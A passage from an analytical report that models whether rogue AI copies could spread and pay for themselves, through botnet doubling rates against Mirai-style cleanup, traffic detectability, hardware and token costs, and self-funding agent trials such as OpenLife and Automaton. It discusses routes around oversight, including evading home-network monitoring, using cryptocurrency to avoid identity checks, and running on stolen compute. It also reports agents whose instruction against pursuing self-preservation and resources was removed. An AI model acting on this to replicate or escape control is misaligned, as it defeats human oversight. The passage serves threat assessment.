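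Tom's Hardware contrasts these times with conventional worms, which can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes. It also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years at 28 hours per device. That figure measures the total work, not how long the spread would take, because new copies can work in parallel. If each copy sets up another in every set-up period, the population doubles each time, and one copy becomes 133,000 after about 17 doublings. This would take 20 days at 28 hours per doubling, or three and a half months at 150 hours.

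The total of 6,300 agent-years is also based on an agent working out the installation from scratch on every device. Once the agent had found commands that worked on one type of box, it could save them in an ordinary script and run it on every identical box. Only unfamiliar devices would then require days of inference. Tom's Hardware itself describes such a hybrid of conventional code and AI, and notes that not every device would have to run a model continuously.

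Losses are a more serious problem for slow copies. If copies double every *T* days and a steady fraction *d* disappears per day, the population grows at a rate of ln 2/*T* − *d*, so it shrinks if *d* is larger than ln 2/*T*. Cleanup of the Mirai botnet gives a rough idea of possible loss rates. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notification. If the losses were steady, *d* would be about 0.18 per day with quarantine and 0.10 without notification.

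The table shows how long one copy would take to grow to 133,000 at these loss rates.

| Set-up time per copy | No losses | Mirai losses, no notification | Mirai losses, quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 20 days | 24 days | 29 days |
| 51 hours | 36 days | 51 days | 81 days |
| 71 hours | 50 days | 85 days | 220 days |
| 150 hours | 106 days | 2.2 years | population shrinks |

Speed therefore determines whether copies spread faster than people remove them. Even quarantine would barely delay the growth at 28 hours per copy, though it would end the outbreak at 150 hours.

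These loss rates may not apply to a rogue model. Mirai stayed only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. A copy that saved its weights and started automatically could survive a restart, which would reduce its losses. But the table assumes that every attempt succeeds and that vulnerable devices never run out, and both assumptions favour the copies.

It also assumes that a copy is as durable as a single device, but the Gemma instance needs all 15 of its boxes. Even at the lower Mirai loss rate, the chance that all 15 would survive 71 hours is 1.4%, so the instance would almost always break down before it finished setting up its first successor. Spare boxes would help, but the same botnet would then support fewer instances, and the agents would have to keep finding and replacing lost boxes. A smaller model that fits on one or two boxes would avoid most of this problem but would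 be less capable.

Tom's Hardware expects that transferring the weights and communicating between boxes that share a model would produce a tremendous amount of easily detected traffic. The weights would total about 1.7 million GB across the botnet, but each box would receive only 0.84 GB, which is less than many films. If the boxes passed on 12 kilobytes per token, as they would for the larger GLM-5.2, each would send less than 5 kilobytes a second while generating text, under a hundredth of what a high-definition video stream uses.

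The experts Live Science quoted on suspicious traffic were talking about monitored company networks. Few people monitor their home network, and a TV box that downloads a lot of data looks normal. An internet provider would be more likely to notice other signs, such as boxes that search for open ports or constantly exchange data with boxes in other homes. If the copies downloaded their weights from a public site such as Hugging Face, the site's operator could also see and block the requests.

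### Phones

Phones have more memory than most TV boxes. Google says in *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* that its small Gemma 4 models run on Android phones, iPhones and the Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists. FINAL-Bench, which publishes compressed versions of open models, recommends a 5 GB model for phones with 8 GB of memory or less. Its version of Gemma 4 26B takes up 11 GB even at 2 bits. The largest practical model for an 8 GB phone is therefore about the size of Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits.

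Models of this size have the same trouble with sequences of steps that Zhou and Freeman found. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) describes tests of Gemma 4 E4B, one of the small versions Google made for such devices, on a laptop. The model passed all 14 checks on using individual tools, but only three of six on acting as an agent in a loop, or five of six when it could write private notes before answering. Six checks are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they were probably far easier than taking over an unfamiliar device.

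A recent high-end phone can read around 70 GB a second from memory, which would limit Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits to about 15 tokens a second, almost 40 times the speed of the 15 TV boxes. But a phone running at full speed soon gets hot and slows down, and its owner would notice the battery draining. Phones are also much harder to take over and keep than TV boxes. Android and iOS isolate apps from each other and restrict what they can do in the background, so a copy would need to exploit a serious security flaw to keep running unnoticed.

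### Edge accelerators

Edge accelerators are chips that run AI models inside devices such as robots, cameras and drones. Nvidia's Jetson boards, a well-known example, are in effect small unified-memory computers. In late 2024, Nvidia measured about 19 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on the $249 Jetson Orin Nano Super. GLM-5.2 installed the same model in Anthropic's experiment. The board was nearly 50 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes and cost less than a third as much, though it ran a smaller model.

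The table gives upper limits for a single copy at 4 bits, calculated from each device's memory bandwidth. Prices are from launch, so they don't reflect the memory shortage.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Price | Qwen3.5-9B, tokens per second | Gemma 4 26B A4B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 GB | 17 GB | $120 | 4 | 9 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 102 GB | $249 | 23 | does not fit |
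| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB | $1,999 | 46 | 110 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB | $3,499 | 61 | 140 |

Real speeds can be much lower on devices that run the model on an ordinary processor, as the Raspberry Pi does. Findley's server has a theoretical bandwidth of up to 119 GB a second, enough to generate 31 tokens a second at 8 bits, but it generated only a sixth as many. It processed existing text at 16 tokens a second, so it would need 1.7 hours to read 100,000 tokens. An agent on such a machine would spend much of its time reading the output of its own commands.

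The larger boards can hold models that are too big for any phone. Nvidia's Jetson AI Lab publishes instructions for running Gemma 4 26B A4B on Jetson boards with more memory. The Jetson AGX Thor could hold a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments. But boards like these cost as much as a good desktop computer and are probably far less common than TV boxes. Many already run a model for their owner, such as one that steers a robot or checks products on an assembly line. A second model would take up memory and slow the first one down, and if a robot started reacting late, a technician would probably inspect it.

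## What a copy costs per hour, and how fast that falls

Premise 3 of the hardware objection is that a copy's hardware costs more per hour than the copy can earn or steal. In late 2026, computing for one copy costs from about 20 cents to more than $70 an hour, depending on the model, the machine and whether several copies share it. The cost of a given level of capability has been falling, with estimates ranging from about 40% a year to more than tenfold a year.

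### Owning a machine

If a copy or its sponsor owns the machine, the hourly cost is

*c* = *P* / *H* + *w* × *e*,

where *P* is the purchase price, *H* is the number of hours the machine runs during its life, *w* is its power draw in kilowatts and *e* is the price of a kilowatt-hour. A machine that runs around the clock for four years has an *H* of about 35,000.

The purchase prices in the table are assumptions, as are the electricity prices of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour at home and 10 cents in the data centre. For the three small machines, the purchase prices are about 30% above those given earlier, to allow for the memory shortage, and the gaming computer includes $1,000 for everything except the card. The $500,000 for a server with eight B200s is a round figure that could easily be too low, since memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according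 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Machine | Assumed price | Power | Cost per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer with an RTX 5090 | $4,250 | 0.7 kW | $0.25 | $6 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, 128 GB | $5,200 | 0.24 kW | $0.19 | $5 |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | $12,300 | 0.3 kW | $0.41 | $10 |
| Server with eight B200s | $500,000 | 16 kW | $16 | $380 |

Electricity accounts for half the hourly cost of the gaming computer but only a tenth of the server's. The server's cost therefore depends mostly on how long it stays useful. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from iXBT, describes a dispute between companies that favour a long accounting life for accelerators and others that consider about three years correct. The server would cost $21 an hour if it lasted three years and $11 an hour if it lasted six. Idle time also raises the hourly cost, so a gaming computer that runs only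 eight hours a day costs 49 cents per hour of use.

The formula ignores resale value, which can be considerable when old chips are in demand. People still buy the V100, which Nvidia released almost ten years ago, and sellers have begun to charge about $200 extra for the version with 32 GB of memory, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

A rogue copy would rarely be able to own hardware, because somebody has to take delivery of the machine, plug it in and pay the electricity bill. These figures therefore apply mainly to copies with a human sponsor. A copy without one would more likely rent.

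### Renting one

In mid-October, the average H100 accelerator rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median price advertised by 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 without a long contract since 1 October, and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

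A rogue copy would probably pay close to the highest of these prices. Large customers get lower rates by signing contracts for months or years, which requires a credit check and a legal identity. The two H100s that Palisade used to run its larger Qwen model would cost $5.48 an hour at the transaction price and $9 at Nebius, or between $132 and $216 a day.

Renting a server with eight B200s from Nebius costs $68 an hour, more than four times the hourly cost of owning one. At that rate, a server that was always rented would earn back its assumed purchase price in about ten months. Few companies rent out computers like the Mac Studio. An owner who wanted to earn back the purchase price within a year would charge about 61 cents an hour for the gaming computer, 64 cents for the DGX Spark and $1.46 for the Mac Studio.

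GPU rents rose sharply during 2026. Data from the price tracker Silicon Data, cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?*, show the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to close to $3 by August, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited from another tracker, Ornn Data. In that data, rents by late October had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

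*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives different percentages from the same data, including 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. These are probably differences from what the chips would have cost if they had lost value steadily over six years, since Andreessen Horowitz puts those differences at 9% to 143%. A 35% rise from just under $2 also agrees with the October transaction price of $2.74.

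The increase was uneven. Ornn's figures for the H100 and B200 fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, then recovered in the spring. That dip is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that rents rose by about 30% in early 2026. The difference may be because the trackers cover different providers and contracts. The two sources are consistent for the rest of the year. By 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour, or $76 for a server of eight. This is an implied price, so it isn't directly comparable with Silicon Data's.

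A copy with $10,000 and no income could have rented two H100s for at least 104 days at the January price, but for only 76 days at October's transaction price.

### The cost of the tokens

An hourly cost is useful only alongside the amount of work done in that hour. The next table assumes that each machine runs at half the speed its memory bandwidth allows, and that it spends half of each hour writing and the other half reading and waiting for commands to finish.

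| Machine and model | Tokens written per hour | Cost per million, owned | Cost per million, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer, dense 27B model | 117,000 | $2.10 | $5.20 |
| DGX Spark, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 49,500 | $3.90 | $13 |
| Mac Studio, GLM-5.2 | 54,000 | $7.50 | $27 |
| Eight B200s, 100 instances of GLM-5.2 | 16.2 million | $1 | $4.20 |

The most expensive machine is the cheapest per token when it runs many copies in a batch. Each of the 100 copies on the rented server costs 68 cents an hour, less than half the rent of a Mac Studio, and writes three times as fast as a copy on the Mac. A single copy on the same server would cost the full $68 an hour, or $1,632 a day. Three B200s could hold GLM-5.2's 4-bit weights for $25.50 an hour, if the cloud company rents them in threes. The hardware objection therefore holds for a single large copy on rented accelerators, but the cost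 per copy is much lower for a group or for one copy on a desktop computer.

A copy can also buy tokens from a provider. It then pays for both the text it writes and the accumulated text it sends at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Between 90% and 94% of the tokens were text that the provider had already processed and cached, 3% to 7% were new input, and about 3% were output. But output made up 50% to 54% of the cost. These figures imply that an output token costs five times as much as a new input token and about fifty times as much as a cached one.

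Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest commercial models of late 2026, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. If cached input gets the same 90% discount as with Kimi K3, an agent with this mix would pay $37 to $40 in total for each million tokens it writes. At the Mac Studio's 54,000 tokens an hour, that is about $2 an hour for a model much stronger than GLM-5.2.

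At the cheap end, using a provider costs about as much as running a private machine. An agent using Gemma 4 26B A4B at Amazon's prices, with the low-effort mix from the coding tasks, would pay $0.96 per million tokens written if cached text were 90% cheaper, and $3.90 without the discount. A gaming computer writing 180,000 tokens an hour with the same model would cost $1.40 per million if owned, or $3.40 if rented.

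Another advantage of buying tokens is that an idle copy costs almost nothing, though the copy then depends on the API provider. A rented machine costs the same whether or not it is working, but a copy that uses an API for one hour a day pays only for that hour's tokens and a small server for its files and tools. With two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, the server would cost about 5 cents an hour at Nebius's new prices, or $1.15 a day.

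### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The best-known estimates of falling prices concern the price per token. Epoch AI took the scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that later matched each one. The price fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4's score on doctoral-level science questions. Epoch warned that the fastest falls had all come in the most recent year and might not last. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a similar calculation by Stanford's *AI Index*, in which the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

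Price per token is an incomplete measure of cost because some models use many more tokens than others. Reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer, can be expensive per answer even when their tokens are cheap. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's token counts on a benchmark by the lowest market prices at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then regressed the logarithm of cost on score and date. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

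Better algorithms account for an estimated threefold improvement, or about that, each year, based on the trend for open-weight models after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This improvement matters for a copy on its own machine because it reduces the computing needed and doesn't depend on providers accepting lower profits.

The evidence is weakest for the kind of work most like what a rogue instance would do. Gundlach and colleagues had 93 models for the science questions but only 19 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, and the margin of error for SWE-bench Verified was wide enough to include no progress at all. They also excluded cases where a model's price rose, reasoning that these usually meant a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model.

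Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives a newer estimate that also counts the tokens each model used. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on graduate-level science questions at about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at 0.04 cents per question.

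The cost of a given capability falls more slowly over time. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost dropped by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a score and by 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. These are about 75-fold and fivefold declines a year. The slowdown may occur because the first developer to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but the two researchers did not test this explanation. For a copy that needs only a fixed level of skill, the slower rate eventually becomes the relevant one.

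### A much slower estimate

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far smaller decline. Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell by 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A hedonic index, which uses a regression to estimate what a given amount of capability costs across all the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year.

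New models account for the difference, because developers seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale but introduce better ones at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The estimated decline of 40% a year has a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, and other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale give central estimates of up to 59%. Zhu also found signs that models may have seen the questions from six benchmarks during training. Excluding those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models but lowered the estimated decline to about 30% a year.

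The first version of the paper, from August 2026, also reported a result for the price per completed task, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. That result relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all earlier months. Of the three per-task series in the revised paper, two rise and one falls, and each trend's margin of error includes zero. The series cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they can't refute the 13-fold decline either.

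### Why the measures disagree

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What it prices | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to March 2025 | benchmark score | a token from the cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, from 2023 | benchmark score | an answer from the cheapest model | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | benchmark score | a benchmark run at the lowest prices | 5- to 10-fold |
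| Zhu, hedonic, 2025–2026 | position on a capability scale | a token, across all models on sale | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, matched-model, 2025–2026 | the model itself | a token from that model | 1.07-fold |

The estimates differ partly because Epoch's figures assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu's hedonic index averages over every model on the market, including poor bargains. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above certain levels of capability, and its price fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, so choosing the cheapest model doesn't explain the whole gap.

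The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. An index of token prices misses this saving unless its capability scale rates the newer model highly enough.

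The price of matching a recent, difficult AI result falls much faster than the price of matching an old, easy one. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Developers who train small models on material similar to the benchmarks would make prices appear to fall faster than they do in practice. Epoch AI considers its per-token figures unusually vulnerable to this problem and prefers a rough estimate of a five- to tenfold fall per year.

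The slowest estimate, the 7% from the matched-model index, applies to a copy that keeps running the same model. It gains from better chips and inference software, but not from the smaller, more efficient models that produce most of the savings. To get those savings, it would have to switch to a different model. An API-based copy could do this by changing one setting and keep its identity, which is in its text files, whereas a weight-based copy would be replacing itself.

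### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

Token prices can fall while rents rise because an accelerator produces more tokens per hour than it used to. The cost of a token is the hourly rent divided by the tokens produced in that hour. If rents double and hourly output rises fivefold, the cost per token falls by 60%.

New chips provide some of this increase. Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for a B300, 1.8 times its price for an H200. If a B300 served eight times as many agents as an H200, as Epoch calculates for the closely related GB300, the cost per agent would fall by 78%. If it served four times as many, the cost would fall by 56%. A B300 in an ordinary eight-chip server would gain less because it is linked to fewer chips. Smaller models that do the work of larger ones save money on any chip.

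Cheaper tokens may even push rents up. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that more efficient models have led people to use so much more AI that demand for chips has grown, just as efficient steam engines increased coal consumption (the Jevons paradox). Token use climbed steeply from the spring of 2026, when rents began to recover, but the published data don't separate this effect from the effects of shortages of chips, data-centre space or electricity.

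A lone copy benefits little from the new chips, because most of their advantage is in serving many requests at once. A B200 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100 but costs 1.9 times as much at Nebius, so a single copy's tokens cost only about a fifth less. Rents rose by more than that during 2026, so a copy that rented its own accelerators and kept the same model all year was worse off by the end.

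### Whether agents become more expensive at the frontier

All these estimates hold the level of performance fixed. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asked what the best available performance costs, and reached a gloomier conclusion. Ord started from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes half the time. He used METR's chart of how each model's horizon grows as it spends more on tokens, and divided the cost by the horizon to get a price per hour of human work. This differs from the hourly cost in premise 3, which is per hour of elapsed time.

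Every model in the chart has a point at which this price is lowest, which Ord calls the sweet spot. The price there ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The price rises steeply near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks. Since the models fail half of the tasks at these lengths, a completed two-hour task would cost about $480 with GPT-5, twice what the engineer would charge.

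Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. He concluded that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing, and that practical uses will lag further behind it over time. He calls this moderate evidence and cautions that the chart covers few models, that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high because METR had estimated them from an older model, and that he didn't plot cost against release date.

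Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with the reply that the cost of an AI's work should be compared with the cost of a human doing the same task. Longer tasks take a person more hours and a model more tokens. If both costs grow in proportion, the model is as cheap relative to a person as it was before. On this view, a new model that completes longer tasks at the same small fraction of the human cost has really improved, and only gains that require a rising fraction of that cost will run out.

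Supporters of this reply believe that most of the progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but they illustrate it with invented curves rather than measurements. Ord's chart provides some support, because Grok 4 had the same sweet-spot price as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the correlation he found across all the models is evidence against their view. Settling the question would require cost curves for many more models, ordered by release date.

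Epoch AI objects that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best at its release, so the chart can't show how cheap the same ability becomes afterwards. At the fastest rate of decline Epoch considers plausible, a job that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch adds that the decline could slow. Models below some size may not be capable of general work as agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

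The three positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Ord asks how much the best performance costs when it first becomes possible, Greenblatt asks whether AI labour is becoming less cost-effective than human labour, and Epoch asks how the price of an existing ability changes. METR (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's score at a high level of spending from the spending needed to reach a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in one dataset. The cost of reaching a given score fell quickly, while the typical cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose as developers moved to larger models and longer reasoning.

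### Fixed skill or frontier skill

Epoch's description applies to a rogue instance that only has to stay above the capability floor. The table shows what the necessary work would cost later, at four of the measured rates, if it cost $100 a day at first.

| Annual fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | $7.70 | $0.60 |
| 5-fold (low end of Gundlach and colleagues) | $20 | $4 |
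| 40% (Zhu, all models on sale) | $60 | $36 |
| 7% (Zhu, same model) | $93 | $87 |

The cost stays nearly unchanged only in the last row, which describes a copy that never changes its model. The rates come from exam questions, puzzles and posted prices, and nobody has measured how the cost of keeping a copy running for months has changed. If running for months depends on long-range planning that small models lack, its cost could fall more slowly than the price of a correct answer to a chemistry question.

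A copy that has to match the newest models may cost more to run over time, even though each old ability gets cheaper. It would have to match them if it competed with current commercial agents for work or tried to break into systems that such agents defend. Its opponents would also be increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, and few rogue copies could expect their income to grow that fast.

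## Paying for a copy: earned income and stolen computing

Premise 3 of the hardware objection compares the cost of a copy's hardware with what the copy can earn or steal. So far, earning money honestly looks less viable than stealing. In the best-documented trials, people gave AI agents money and left them to pay their own bills, and the agents earned only a small fraction of their costs. A copy that runs on a stolen account or a hijacked server pays no rent, but it has to find new hosts as owners shut the old ones down.

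### Conditions for surviving and multiplying

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse AI systems that pay for their own operation and keep running without human help. Such a system survives if

expected income ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts,

with all amounts measured over the same period, such as a week. Accelerators or tokens are therefore only part of the bill. An unreliable model also pays for the work it gets wrong.

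A copy can meet this condition for years without multiplying. For the population to grow, Qu and colleagues require copies to start successors faster than other people take copies down. Money links the two conditions. Let *r* be a copy's daily income, *c* its daily costs and *F* the price of setting up another host, including a reserve for the successor to live on until it earns. The copy needs *F*/(*r* − *c*) days to save that much. If shutdowns happen at random and a copy lasts *L* days on average, the growth condition used for the TV boxes becomes

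*F*/(*r* − *c*) < 0.69 × *L*.

The factor 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. It is less than 1 because some copies disappear before paying for a successor.

A weight-based copy that rented two H100s at October's average transaction price would pay about $132 a day. If it spent another $8 a day on a small server, fees and failed attempts, its running costs would be about $140 a day. If a new host cost $1,400, that would equal ten days of running costs.

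| Income per day | Surplus per day | Time to pay for another host | Average lifetime needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | −$20 | never | no growth |
| $160 | $20 | 70 days | 101 days |
| $210 | $70 | 20 days | 29 days |
| $280 | $140 | 10 days | 14 days |

At $160 a day, the copy could run indefinitely, but the number of copies would shrink unless the average copy went undisturbed for more than three months.

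Cheaper computing makes growth easier because it raises the surplus and lowers the price of the next host. A copy of a 27B model on a rented gaming computer would cost about $23 a day with the same extras, or $230 for ten days. With a surplus of $20 a day, it could cover those ten days for another host in less than 12 days instead of 70.

A copy must also be able to spend what it earns. Banks require proof of identity, which an AI system doesn't have. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-supporting agents to use cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, accepts it, as do some cloud companies. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. Stablecoins, the dollar-pegged tokens that many agents use, are less protected. Circle, which issues the stablecoin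 USDC, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address.

### Automaton

Automaton is a widely publicised attempt to build a self-supporting agent. Sigil Wen's company Conway Research released it as open-source software in early 2026. According to the project's description, *Automaton*, the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet when it first starts and uses it to pay for servers and inference. It switches to a cheaper model and acts less often when its balance runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with a surplus can start a "child" on a new server, fund the child's wallet and write its first instructions. These agents are API-based copies that depend on Conway's cloud service and on the companies whose models it offers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

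The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, mentions thousands of running agents, and $1,000 server credits that agents used up within minutes. These figures measure interest and spending but don't show whether any agent covered its costs. An agent's survival wouldn't show this either, because the software includes a command that lets the agent's creator add money.

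Conway Research advertises Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence, but its project description gives no income for any agent, so the slogan isn't evidence that Automaton can do this. The built-in rules also forbid spam, fraud and break-ins, and they tell the agent to accept shutdown rather than cause harm. Even audited accounts would therefore show only what an agent can earn honestly.

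### Six agents with $600 each

A Japanese trial called OpenLife offers better evidence, though a popular account of it gets the result wrong. In August 2026, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated a claim from a thread on X that researchers had given six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five had reportedly run out of money, while the sixth, called sami, had supported itself for five months with odd jobs and book sales. Enterprise DNA warned readers that it had not seen the primary source.

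*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day for computing, and the agents still depended on outside money in mid-June, about twelve weeks into the trial. Sami could have become self-supporting between then and August, but it had not lived on its own income from the start.

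The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw, which woke them at intervals and gave them access to tools and websites. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, ran on a local copy of Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

In the blog post *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget*, sami openlife (2026) reported no income after four days and computing costs of $12 to $15 a day. The agent had submitted four pieces of code for advertised rewards worth $375, but the project's page then vanished. It had also bid on jobs at a marketplace for AI agents, where each job drew 16 to 29 competing bids, and published 14 articles on one site that together received 35 views. At $12 to $15 a day, $600 lasts 40 to 50 days, which is consistent with the researchers' account that the allowance began 43 days after sami's start.

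In a later post, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent reported one $50 contract from its second week and nothing since. Two writing sites had blocked its accounts, a third had limited its posts, and it had found no work on two job markets. The $2,370 is probably not a measured cost, because it equals 79 days at a budget of $30 a day, twice the allowance in the researchers' account.

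On day 85, a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, so they evidently didn't count the $50 contract. Even with both payments, sami earned an average of 65 cents a day, about 5% of the lowest estimate of its computing costs.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the agents' software, which was not yet good enough for sustained self-directed work, and to the internet, where the agents had almost no way to earn money. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs are designed for human users, and many websites allow AI agents as tools but exclude them when they act for themselves. Early in the trial, one agent also wasted most of its daily budget by waking every five minutes and going back to sleep.

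The trial may understate what an agent could earn, because nobody told these agents to maximise income. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and others built games and websites. On the other hand, the researchers created accounts for the agents and repaired failures, help that a rogue instance wouldn't have. In late April they also removed OpenClaw's standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation or resources. The agents then started many more activities without prompting, but still couldn't cover their costs.

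### Good work without customers

In another trial, an agent's only task was to pay for itself. In August 2026 an individual in Poland gave it 21.5 USDC and a server. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a request for research funding, reports that the agent's wallet held 22.61 USDC a month later. The owner estimates that the server costs about $10 a day, so the agent earned $1.11 against a bill of roughly $300. (The request describes the income as 125 times too small, but its figures imply about 270 times.) The trial is small and the owner reported it himself, though anyone can check the wallet's balance on a public ledger.

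The agent entered 50 bounties, which are tasks with an advertised reward, and the organisers rejected none of its entries. It won two first places, one against 128 people, so poor work doesn't seem to have been the problem. All its income came from bounties that humans had posted, and it never sold a product or service of its own.

The owner then looked for buyers on x402, a payment network on which software agents can buy services from one another. Its registry had 15,155 listings on 21 August, with total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service made 68% of the sales, and the median listing earned two cents a month. The remaining sales, about $10,000, would have covered the $300 monthly bills of only 34 agents, even if agents had kept all of it as income. By 31 August the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings.

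A few agents have reportedly done much better. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, a post on the small-business forum Indie Hackers, the owner of an agent called Earendel says it made $880 in seven days from 26 sales of prompt collections it had written for AI models. That is enough to buy a small Mac. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that earned around $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts.

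| Agent | Reported income | Period | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| sami, including the $50 contract | $55 | 85 days | $0.65 |
| Agent in the Manifund request | $1.11 | one month | $0.04 |
| Blog-writing agent | $200 | one week | $29 |
| Earendel | $880 | one week | $126 |

Earendel's income would almost pay for two H100s if it lasted, but the post gives some reason to doubt that it would. Four buyers paid $334.50, 38% of the total, and odd amounts such as $77 and $57.50 suggest that buyers chose what to pay. The owner also documented the experiment in public and streamed the arrival of the computer. Some customers were probably supporting an entertaining project rather than buying prompts, and a rogue instance in hiding couldn't attract money that way. People also like to publish success stories like these two, while owners whose agents earned nothing have less reason to write about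 them.

### How reliability affects profit

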